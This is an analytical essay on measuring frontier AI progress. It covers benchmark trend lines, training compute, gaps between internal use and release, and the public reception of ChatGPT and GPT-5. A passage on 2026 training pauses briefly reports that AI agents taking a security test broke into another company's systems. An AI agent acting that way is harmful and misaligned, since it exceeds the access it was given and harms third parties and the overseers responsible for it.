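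High scores short of 100% also give imprecise ECI estimates. Using a simplified version of the index, *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates that a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4. Bogaart and colleagues published the score of 174 only two days after Fable 5.2's release, and it may still change, as Astra's early score did.

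Comparing scores within the November edition avoids the change of method. Fable 5.2 scored five points above Astra about two months after Astra came out. At 14 points a year, the expected gain was about two and a half points, so the actual gain was twice that. Astra's score of 169 was already about three points above the September line, though well within its interval. Both records since September have therefore been above the old trend, Fable 5.2 by more than Astra.

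The choice of series matters less for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5. Fable 5.2 is clearly above trend on both, about five months ahead of the industry line and about nine months ahead of the line through Anthropic's models up to Opus 4.6, if both September lines are comparable with its score. OpenAI soon shared the advance with GPT-6.2 Astra, released in the same month as Fable 5.2. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists them as the top two models on the ECI.

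### Telling the patterns apart

Later Claude models suggest that Mythos Preview's lead over Anthropic's past trend was not temporary. If it had been, no Claude model would have beaten Mythos Preview until the old trend caught up, around September 2026, but Mythos 5 arrived as an upgrade in June. Fable 5.2 was also further above the trend in November than Fable 5 had been in June, whereas a temporary lead would have shrunk.

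Distinguishing a level shift from a slope change requires a longer series, because after a level shift the slope ratio should fall as new models extend the later line. Over a full year, a single 5.8-point shift would leave a ratio of about 1.4 to 1.6, depending on the fitting method. METR estimates a 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's internal index since October 2025. Mythos Preview's lead alone would produce a smaller increase, so Anthropic either sped up or made another one-off advance.

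In cybersecurity, a temporary lead of seven months over the old trend would have run out around November 2026, but Mythos 5 extended it somewhat. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete simulated attacks, Epoch AI lists 16.6% for Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5. Anthropic likewise described Mythos 5 as only modestly better than Mythos Preview at security tasks. A level shift would require the best models of late 2026 and 2027, from any developer, to stay about seven months ahead of the old trend, and a slope change would require that lead to keep growing.

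Almost all the relevant data for Fable 5.2 are still to come. Bogaart and colleagues mention the debate about AI speeding up AI research, but stress that the score is "just one data point". The table shows what the ECI frontier would be under each pattern. The September line serves as the old trend, and the slope change is assumed to double the pace to 28 points a year.

| Date | Temporary lead | Level shift | Slope change |
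|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 174 | 176 | 178 |
| 1 April 2027 | 174 | 180 | 185 |
| 1 July 2027 | 177 | 183 | 192 |

In January the three predictions are only two points apart, less than the usual error margin of about three points, so a single new record at 176 would not show which is right. By April the prediction for a temporary lead is six points below the one for a level shift, and several models from different companies near 180 would be good evidence against a temporary lead. A smaller slope change would take longer to distinguish from a level shift. If the pace rose by half instead of doubling, the frontier would be at about 182 in April, only two points above the level shift, and at about 188 in July.

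## Calendar time or compute on the horizontal axis

Epoch AI's trend lines and METR's doubling times measure progress against calendar time. Developers planning a new model more often measure it against compute, because they have to pay for compute. A release can be far above trend when plotted against one and exactly on trend when plotted against the other.

### The same models on two axes

Suppose every tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points to a model's capability. Three hypothetical developers each release one model a year, and each starts with one unit of compute and a capability of 100.

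| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady scaling: compute | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Steady scaling: capability | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 |
| Rare steps: compute | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Rare steps: capability | 100 | 100 | 120 | 120 | 140 |
| New method: compute | 1 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| New method: capability | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 |

The developer that scales up in rare steps makes no gains for a year and then gains 20 points at once. Its scores form a staircase when plotted against date, but when plotted against the logarithm of compute, they lie on the same straight line as the steady developer's.

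The developer with the new method has the same scores as the steady one, so a chart of its scores by date shows nothing unusual. But in year 3 it gained 10 points without using more compute, because it had found a method that raised scores as much as a tenfold increase in compute would. On the compute chart, its score jumps vertically at that point, and its later models stay 10 points above the old line.

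AI developers scale up training compute in large steps. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI used to increase it about a hundredfold with each numbered GPT generation. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models across the industry has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes almost three years.

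Hardware also makes small steps awkward. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI's chief system architect on training GPT-4.5, which aimed at a tenfold increase. No single cluster had enough capacity, so OpenAI had to learn to train across several at once.

### How OpenAI predicted GPT-4

GPT-4 is the best-documented case of a model that surprised the public more than its developer. OpenAI had predicted two aspects of its performance from much smaller models trained in similar ways.

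The first was its loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI fitted the curve

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

where C is training compute, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain however much compute a developer used. The smaller models had at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after training began, without looking at partial results, and GPT-4's final loss matched it closely. The test text was OpenAI's own internal code, which was not in the training data.

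Loss says little about what a model can do, so OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve the programming problems in HumanEval. Here it used models with at most a thousandth of the compute and a similar curve:

−average of ln(pass rate) = αC⁻ᵏ

If each tenfold increase in compute halves the negative logarithm of the pass rate, a pass rate of 1% rises to 10%, 32%, 56% and 75% over four such increases. A skill can therefore go from almost absent to fairly reliable along a curve that the developer can extrapolate.

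But OpenAI could make these predictions only for problems that the small models sometimes solved, because a model that never solves a problem has a pass rate of zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. The method thus left out the problems on which a new ability would first appear, which matter most in a debate about jumps.

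Extrapolating from smaller models would have predicted the wrong direction of change on Hindsight Neglect, another of OpenAI's tests. In it, a model must judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds when the outcome suggests otherwise. Among earlier models, the larger ones did worse, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI reported no advance predictions for the bar exam or MMLU.

Forecasts across such large gaps in compute may not work as well elsewhere. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) repeated the exercise with Pythia, a family of small open models. It withheld the results of the model trained with the most compute and predicted that model's pass rate from those trained with less. The forecasts were useful when the models used for the fit came within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. When the fit used only smaller models, the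 errors grew and the fitted curve became unreliable. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast covered a factor of 1,000, but on problems OpenAI had picked because small models could show progress on them.

There is good evidence that loss and the skills already visible in small models improve smoothly with compute as long as the training method stays the same. This is consistent with GPT-4 arriving several months ahead of the calendar-time trend. The evidence doesn't show that every skill is predictable, and it doesn't cover changes in the training method.

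### Reasoning models on three axes

Before o1, "training compute" mostly meant pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Epoch AI estimates that most language models until then used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything that came after it. Starting with o1, reasoning models let developers also scale up reinforcement learning and the inference compute used for each answer.

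OpenAI plotted o1's accuracy on AIME against the logarithm of training compute and, separately, of test-time compute. Accuracy rose smoothly in both plots. OpenAI gave no amounts of compute, though, so outsiders can see the shape of the curves but cannot place other models on them.

A single model can score much higher when it uses more compute at inference. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and tested it on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. With the 50 submissions per problem that the rules allowed, it scored 213 points, near the middle of the human field. With 10,000 submissions, the same model scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. Some of that gain came from relaxing the rules, since the extra submissions gave the model more chances to be marked right.

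The table places four OpenAI models on the three axes. The scores come from the September 2026 edition of the ECI, and the descriptions of compute are based mainly on outside estimates.

| Model | ECI | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning for reasoning | Inference per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 129.4 | similar in scale to GPT-4 | little or none | low |
| o1 (December 2024) | 142.7 | probably the same as GPT-4o | substantial | high |
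| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 137.6 | about 10 times GPT-4 | little or none | low |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150.0 | probably less than GPT-4.5 | more than o1 | high |

o1's benchmark scores show a jump when plotted against pretraining compute. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. Epoch AI fitted an S-curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute for OpenAI's models, read off the compute that corresponded to o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's compute. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the ratio was about nine. The reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

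The ECI gives a similar figure. GPT-4.5 scored 11.4 points more than the original GPT-4, with about ten times the pretraining compute. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 11.4 points, GPT-4o would have needed about 15 times as much to gain the 13.3 points that separate it from o1. This is probably an underestimate, because some of GPT-4.5's gain must have come from two years of better methods rather than from compute.

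Counting inference compute removes part of the leap. Epoch AI compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking, and found that training and thinking contributed about equally to the gain. If the total gain were tenfold, each would account for roughly a factor of three. But extended thinking also made the model write 10 to 20 times as much text, so someone who pays for every answer would get a large improvement at a much higher price, a smaller leap than the training figures suggest. Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain because it had few models to fit and had to guess which ones were related. For the Claude pair, the plausible range for the total gain ran from nothing to a hundredfold.

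GPT-4.5 looked disappointing by release date, because it came out after o1 and scored lower, but it did as well as a forecaster should have expected from its pretraining compute. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow drew a curve through eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months, a period short enough for methods to have changed little. Extending the curve by the tenfold increase in pretraining compute from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 gave a prediction that GPT-4.5 met or slightly beat.

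GPT-4.5 was not a good investment, even though returns to pretraining were smooth. Developers had been using so little compute for reinforcement learning that they could triple it cheaply, and Epoch AI estimates that this helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute.

### GPT-5 and the backward step

GPT-5 makes a chart of capability against training compute look absurd. It scored 12 points more than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI very likely used less compute to train it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that another hundredfold step would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining. (A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and 10²⁷ is a thousand trillion trillion of them.)

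Epoch AI explains the choice with an illustrative budget. With the older methods, a developer might spend $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, the phase that includes reinforcement learning. With the new methods, it could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI argues that this would have required more experiments and training data than OpenAI had time for, given the competitive pressure to release something.

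The same pattern holds for other leading models of the period. Most of those released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3, used less than three times its training compute. Yet o3 scored 21 points more than GPT-4. At 11.4 points for each tenfold increase in compute, a threefold increase accounts for between five and six of those points. Better methods, more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning must explain most of the rest. This is roughly in line with *My picture of the present in AI*, which attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress to better algorithms.

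Gains that require so little additional compute can't continue for long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for reasoning training is growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, reasoning training that started with a hundredth of the compute used for pretraining would match it in eight months, and every further increase would then require a lot more compute. Epoch AI therefore expected total training compute to start growing again with the next generation of models.

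### What is known about Mythos Preview's compute

Claude Mythos Preview might be an example of that return to scale, but Anthropic has not published its training compute. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Ryan Greenblatt's speculation, based on Anthropic's overall supply of computing power, that the model was trained with around 10²⁷ FLOP. He expected the gains to come largely from bigger or better pretraining. The article also mentions leaked information that placed the model in a new tier, larger than the Opus models.

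If the guess of 10²⁷ FLOP is right, the model was large but not extraordinary for its date. It would have used twice the estimated compute of Grok 4, which xAI had released nine months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, used 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but marks this figure as speculative. Compared with that estimate, compute would have grown nearly sevenfold in ten and a half months, whereas a growth rate of fivefold a year would have produced about a fourfold increase.

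Compute estimates are too uncertain to show whether extra compute accounts for the model's 5.8-point lead over Anthropic's earlier trend. If a point on Anthropic's private index is roughly equivalent to a point on the ECI, the lead corresponds to about three times the compute that the trend implied. But Epoch AI's estimate for Opus 4 alone ranges from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the starting point is uncertain by a factor of four, which is larger than the effect to be explained.

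Beren (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, doubts that scale was the main reason for the model's gains in cybersecurity. He suspects that it was the first model Anthropic seriously trained with reinforcement learning to carry out and defend against cyberattacks. The task suits this kind of training because a computer can check whether an attack worked. On his account, the gains should be plotted against the amount of reinforcement learning, and a chart of pretraining compute would show them as an unexplained jump.

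Both explanations could be partly right, and nothing Anthropic has published settles the matter. A larger model would raise scores in every area, and special training would explain why the lead was bigger in cybersecurity than elsewhere. The two explanations lead to different forecasts, because a rival would need a very large computing cluster to copy a gain from scale but might copy a gain from special training with a smaller model.

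### Why the compute axis is getting harder to use

The most obvious problem with using compute is missing figures. OpenAI's GPT-4 report highlighted the model's predictability but withheld its training compute. For later models, analysts rely on limited disclosures. Willison (2025) records a message in which Anthropic told a writer that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. From comments like this, Epoch AI derives a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the ends of that range are well over a year apart.

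Epoch AI inferred Claude 3.5 Sonnet's compute from its benchmark scores. That may be a sensible way to fill a gap in a database, but the result is useless for testing whether scores follow compute, because the model will lie near the curve used to estimate its compute.

Even if developers disclosed all their compute, it would still be unclear how much to count toward each model. Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 covers only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included. A large model can also generate training data for a small one, and it isn't clear whether the small model's total should include the large model's compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents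 estimates of how much compute five leading developers devote to research, training and inference. These estimates help show how much compute a company has available, but not how much it used for a particular model.

Efficiency gains add another difficulty, because the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. Analysts often correct for this with "effective compute", which multiplies the actual compute by the improvement in methods. Estimates of that improvement vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of around three- or fourfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 60-fold, based on how quickly the minimum compute needed to match an existing level of capability has fallen. Compute increased tenfold over the two years from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Effective compute would have grown 90-fold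 if methods improved threefold a year, and 36,000-fold if they improved 60-fold a year.

A single correction factor may not exist. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* distinguishes methods that help models of every size from methods whose benefit depends on how much compute the developer uses. The reasoning can also be circular, because an analyst who measures efficiency by the capability a model reaches, and then plots capability against effective compute, will get a smooth line whether or not progress was smooth.

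An August 2026 audit, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), measured gaps in the record by collecting public data on 62 AI systems and counting how many had both an estimate of training compute and a time horizon from METR.

| | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in the sample | 27 | 35 |
| With a training compute estimate | 8 | 35 |
| With a METR time horizon | 26 | 0 |
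| With both | 7 | 0 |

Only seven systems in the sample had both a benchmark score and a compute estimate, and none of the closed models from 2026 had a compute estimate. The gaps depend on the developer, the date and whether the weights are public, so they are not random. Costa can draw a line through the seven points but warns that it can't separate the effect of compute from that of algorithms, data or inference effort.

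The sample is selective, which is most limiting for the time horizon. The ECI covers many open-weight models, so analysts can still study how general capability varies with compute among those. But these models trail the frontier, and their developers may have borrowed from the leading developers. For the strongest models of 2026, outsiders have little information beyond dates and scores.

### Warning and predictability

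Calendar time is the right axis for measuring how much warning society gets. Schools, hospitals and regulators adapt over months and years, and a 20-point jump in a day is equally disruptive to them whether or not it fits a curve in the developer's internal data. Dates are also practical because everyone can read them.

Compute is the right axis for asking how predictable the technology is, and some definitions of continuous progress refer to inputs like compute instead of dates. If capability follows compute smoothly, a developer about to start a training run ten times larger than its last one can estimate the new model's capabilities in advance and prepare safeguards while it is still training. This can work for broad measures, as it did for GPT-4, but it can fail for a particular skill, as it did for Hindsight Neglect.

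People outside a developer can foresee a predictable leap only if they know the developer's plans. In the invented example, the leap in year 2 will surprise people who follow only the releases, but not those who have heard that the second developer is building a cluster 100 times larger. News of a cluster would not have helped anyone predict o1, because its developer had found a new quantity to scale up, which curves fitted to pretraining compute did not include.

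## Internal development and release dates

Outsiders seldom know a developer's plans and know little about a finished model until it comes out. Epoch AI's table of ECI scores lists a version release date and a publication date for each model, but not when training ended or when the company's own staff first used the model. Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, at successive stages of training, and often let their own researchers work with an early one. The release lag is the time a model exists inside a company before its public release.

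### When a lag bends the curve

Suppose the best model inside a company improves by b points a year. The gain the public sees from one release to the next is then

gain = b × (time between releases − change in the lag)

with both times in years. If the lag is constant, the last term is zero, and the public curve has the same shape as the internal one but runs later. If the lag grows, the public gain is too small, and when the lag shrinks again, the gain is too large. The false jump equals the yearly rate times the extra delay that has just ended. At 15 points a year, six months of extra delay produce a false jump of 7.5 points, after a flat stretch that hid the same amount of progress.

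The invented company below improves by 15 points a year and normally releases a model every half-year. The table shows its best public score.

| Half-year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant lag | 100 | 107.5 | 115 | 122.5 | 130 |
| Third model six months late, improved meanwhile | 100 | 107.5 | 107.5 | 122.5 | 130 |
| Third model six months late, unchanged | 100 | 107.5 | 107.5 | 115 | 130 |
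| Lag grows by three months a year | 100 | 107.5 | 113.1 | 118.8 | 124.4 |

In the second row, the late model gains 15 points over the previous model, twice the usual step. In the third row, the late model gains only the usual step and falls 7.5 points below the old trend. The double step comes with the next and final model, which the company releases on schedule. AI Impacts' measure subtracts the time since the last record, which removes the false jump in the second row. It doesn't remove the one in the third row, where it would count the final model as six months early.

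The last row looks like a lasting slowdown, from 15 points a year to 11.25, although research never slowed. A shrinking lag would look like an acceleration, but it can explain very little of the acceleration in the ECI. The lag would have to shrink by 16 months every year to make a true pace of 6 points a year look like 14. Even a lag that fell from seven months to zero over two years would raise the apparent pace only from 6 points a year to about 7.8.

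Competition also limits false jumps at the industry's frontier, because one company may release a model while another waits. The median leader on the ECI stays on top for only about seven weeks, so the lead would normally change hands three or four times in six months. A record-breaking model held back unchanged for that long would probably score below a rival's by the time it came out, and so never appear on the frontier. A large false jump requires a company far ahead of the others, or several companies delaying at once.

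### GPT-4 and the meaning of "finished"

OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after it finished training the model. The reference page *GPT 4* dates the training to May through August 2022 and quotes OpenAI's statement that it spent "eight months" on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before the March 2023 launch.

The August date probably marks the end of pretraining, since OpenAI kept adjusting the model's behaviour afterwards and was testing the launch version as late as 10 March. August is still a reasonable date for GPT-4's performance on exam questions. OpenAI gave the model the multiple-choice parts of its exams before and after training it on human feedback, and the average scores were 73.7% and 74.0%. But the outside experts who looked for dangerous behaviour found the version without this training hard to work with, so a product that most people could have used came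 months later.

Dating GPT-4 seven months earlier adds seven months to any lead it had. Measured against the straight line from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its lead would grow from about five months to about a year. This comparison isn't fair, though, because the other models on the line keep their release dates. If they also had a seven-month lag and were dated the same way, GPT-4's lead would be about five months again.

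The lag between training and release is unknown for most models. In early 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been trained 9 to 12 months earlier. Anthropic had released one version in June 2024 and another in October, and he didn't make clear which he meant. The lag was therefore two to five months if he meant the June version, or six to nine if he meant the October one.

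### Two dates for o3

OpenAI showed results for o3 on 20 December 2024 and released the model almost four months later, in mid-April 2025. For each date, the table compares o3's score of 147.1, from the September 2026 edition of the ECI, with Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models. It also shows how the choice of date changes the frontier's half-yearly gains.

| Date used for o3 | Points above trend | Frontier gain, Jul–Dec 2024 | Frontier gain, Jan–Jun 2025 |
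|---|---|---|---|
| Results shown (December 2024) | 6.0 | 17.1 | 0.4 |
| Public release (April 2025) | 1.4 | 12.7 | 4.8 |

With the December date, o3 is about five months ahead of the trend, and progress seems to surge in late 2024 and then stop. If o3 is dated to April instead, it still sets a record but isn't unusually far ahead of the trend. The December row probably overstates, or at least misdescribes, what OpenAI had at the time, because the public o3 was a different model from the preview and nobody has calculated an ECI score for the preview.

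Most of the effect also comes from changing only o3's date. OpenAI had published results for the full o1 in September 2024, 96 days before releasing it. If both models are dated by their first published results, they are 99 days apart instead of 120, and the pace from one to the other is 16 points a year instead of 13. The lag between first results and release was nearly the same for both models, so the curve shifts a few months earlier and its shape barely changes.

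### The model that never came out

Anthropic gives unusually exact dates for Claude Mythos Preview. It released an early version internally on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's systems. Selected partners got access on 7 April. The public first got access to a model of this class on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi calls Mythos Preview the first model since GPT-2 that its developer initially kept from the public altogether.

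The model stood 7.4 points above Anthropic's own earlier trend if dated to February, 5.8 if dated to April and 3.5 if dated to June. The February figure is probably too high, because Anthropic ran nearly all its published tests on the final version, and the model likely improved after that date.

Anthropic's releases didn't follow the order of its progress. Staff began using Mythos Preview just 19 days after Claude Opus 4.6 was released. Anthropic then released Opus 4.7 in April and Opus 4.8 in May, and Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview, which staff had been using since February. In the September 2026 edition, which has no score for Mythos Preview, the company's record rises from 155.0 to 157.7 between February and May, then jumps to 162.5 in June. At least part of that jump had happened inside the company months earlier.

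Nobody could have predicted this lag from Anthropic's published rules. The company states that its safety policy did not require it to withhold the model. It chose to do so largely because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

### Withdrawals, limits and pauses in 2026

Governments also began to affect release dates in 2026. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. These were presumably Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched on 9 June. The frontier cannot fall when a model is withdrawn, so Fable 5's record still dates from its launch, although the public had no access to the model for most of June. Dating the record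 to 1 July instead would move it from half a point above the industry trend to slightly below.

OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. This did not affect the frontier, because GPT-5.6 Sol set no record, but it does make the release date ambiguous in any series of OpenAI's own models.

The delays of summer 2026 are harder to interpret, because they affected training as well as release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened safeguards. OpenAI also stopped some training for two weeks after AI agents taking a security test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It kept larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra on hold for longer, and restarted a big one on 28 August. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following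 rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks.

A pause in training slows progress, while a pause in release only delays when that progress becomes visible. At 14 points a year, a two-week training pause sets progress back about half a point and delays every later model by two weeks unless the developer catches up. The ECI can't separate the two kinds of pause when they happen together. Semafor reports that Astra's phased release began on 3 September, initially to businesses. If OpenAI could have released the same model three or four weeks earlier, the frontier would have risen in August, and the apparent stall of that summer would largely have disappeared.

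Anthropic announced pauses in both release and training at the end of November. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that it had also delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks, and might wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks depend partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold back a model when something looks wrong.

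Six weeks of training add about 1.6 points, too little to detect given the index's usual error margin. The release pause could matter more, because Anthropic held the record when it began. If no rival beats Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 before the pause ends, the frontier will stay flat until then, just as it would if Fable 5.2's lead were temporary. At the recent pace, a four-month pause would hide almost five points of progress, and the next Anthropic release could then look like a breakthrough. A flat frontier in early 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that Fable 5.2's lead was temporary, unless OpenAI and others were releasing new models freely and still not beating its score.

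### How far ahead are the internal models?

Some outside observers guess, mostly from rumours and informal reports, that internal models are about six months ahead of public ones. The documented gaps can't be usefully averaged because they are measured between different events. GPT-4 was released seven months after its pretraining ended, o3 was released four months after its first results were published, and Mythos Preview reached partners six weeks after its first internal use.

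The evidence that companies use models before releasing them is much stronger. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), in a version updated in 2026, finds that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 all appear to have been used internally before release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that the public learns what a model can do only around its release, and that developers may discover some of its abilities only by using it. Even a company's own record of its most capable internal models may therefore lag behind what they can do.

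Whether the lead is growing depends on whether it is measured in time or ability. In months, there is no clear trend. Fifteen weeks passed between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and the public launch of Fable 5, about half of GPT-4's seven-month lag, though the two periods start at different stages. METR's time horizon used to double about every seven months, and at the pace METR reported in November 2026 it doubles about every fifteen weeks, so each lag equals about one doubling. If the lag stayed constant in months, the gap in ability would widen for as long as progress kept accelerating.

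In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected a public release. One thought developers would train a large model, never release it, and use it to train the cheaper models they sell. The best internal model would then have no release date, and the public record would include only the weaker models trained with it. Participants also saw pressures to release models, including the need to earn money from new abilities and a culture of boasting about them. With so few participants, these interviews are better evidence of companies' possible motives than of what companies will do.

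### Dates that would allow a correction

The simplest useful disclosure would be the date of first internal use, published with every release. Anthropic gave this date for Mythos Preview, and a series of such dates would show whether the lag was changing. Waiting until release to publish the date would reveal little about models still in development.

Dates of first internal use would not be enough to track internal progress, because the released model may be better than the one staff first used. Analysts would also need the early checkpoint's scores on a few standard tests, run the same way as the tests at release. They could then plot the internal frontier directly instead of moving the public one back by a guessed number of months. Developers would also have to report how long they paused training and how long they held back a finished model, since only a pause in training slows development.

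The date of a model's first internal use can shift with company policy. OpenAI now requires Astra and similar models to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them, so first internal use will come later relative to training than it used to. Such rules have less effect on when pretraining ends, but reasoning models gain much of their ability after that.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) calls a model "internally deployed" only if it does privileged work inside a company, such as AI research or maintaining the company's core systems. It calls models that are merely not public "unreleased". A disclosure rule limited to internally deployed models would miss a strong model that a company had trained and set aside, and that model might be the most capable one in existence.

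Voluntary figures would be hard to check. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist or what they can do, and that without this information they cannot know what to demand. Until that changes, a company could leave out its strongest internal model and the corrected curve would still look complete.

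## Jumps people noticed and jumps the benchmarks measured

Most people judge AI progress by the models they try, and their impressions often differ from the benchmark record. ChatGPT caused a sensation in 2022 although it scored only slightly better than existing models on standard tests. In 2025, GPT-5 kept the ECI frontier on trend but disappointed many people.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a free "research preview" at the end of November 2022. The company had tuned it from a GPT-3.5 model that finished training early that year (OpenAI, 2022). Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) that software developers had had access to the same basic models for almost a year. John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, said in the same article that the models did not differ much on standard benchmarks. The December 2025 edition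 of the ECI dates GPT-3.5's score to March 2022, so the launch of ChatGPT doesn't appear as a step.

*ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) reported a UBS estimate that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after launch. TikTok took about nine months to reach that number, and Instagram took two and a half years. UBS used traffic data from Similarweb. Willison (2023), in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, distrusted that data because Similarweb estimates traffic partly from browser extensions. He preferred a figure of more than 30 million users, which came from two people with knowledge of the numbers. ChatGPT's makers had expected little of it, so even the lower figure is remarkable.

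Anyone could use ChatGPT for free on a web page, whereas OpenAI had offered its earlier models mainly to programmers. ChatGPT also behaved differently from its predecessor, InstructGPT. OpenAI's launch post compares their answers to a question about Columbus coming to America in 2015. InstructGPT described how much he enjoyed the visit, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506. OpenAI had added conversations to the training data, and Liam Fedus, another of its makers, said this helped a great deal.

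ChatGPT introduced free access, a chat window and new training all at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed to its popularity. Leike said the team didn't understand why it had spread so fast. InstructGPT had been available since January 2022 without attracting much attention, but OpenAI had never marketed it to the public.

### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Fortune (2025) described the launch as a "product and trust crisis" and quoted the critic Gary Marcus, who called the model "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". Yet GPT-5 scores 150.0 in the September 2026 edition of the ECI, close to the 150.1 that Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models gives for its release date.

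The match looks slightly closer than it should because GPT-5 is itself one of the 13 models used to fit the trend line. But a line fitted to only the five earlier reasoning-model records, from o1-mini to o3-pro, gives 150.5. GPT-5 came about two weeks later than that line predicts, a negligible difference given the error margins.

How big an improvement a user saw depended on the model they had been using before. The table uses the September 2026 edition.

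| Previous model | Release | ECI | Gain on switching to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 129.4 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 12.4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.9 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | 2.5 |

GPT-5's version number made GPT-4 the natural comparison, and GPT-5 scored 24 points higher. But OpenAI's earlier releases had already achieved about nine-tenths of that gain. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* recounts that the company repeatedly delayed GPT-5 and released GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini in the meantime. If it had released nothing between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the whole gain would have appeared as a single jump.

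People who had followed the releases were therefore comparing GPT-5 with o3 while expecting an improvement large enough to justify a new version number. An expert quoted in Puck's article *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) called GPT-5 a disappointment relative to expectations "given that it's the big version number", and thought GPT-4.2 would have been a better name. OpenAI's marketing had raised expectations further. Before the launch, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted a picture of the Death Star, the giant weapon from *Star Wars*, according to TechTalks' *OpenAI’s GPT-5* (2025).

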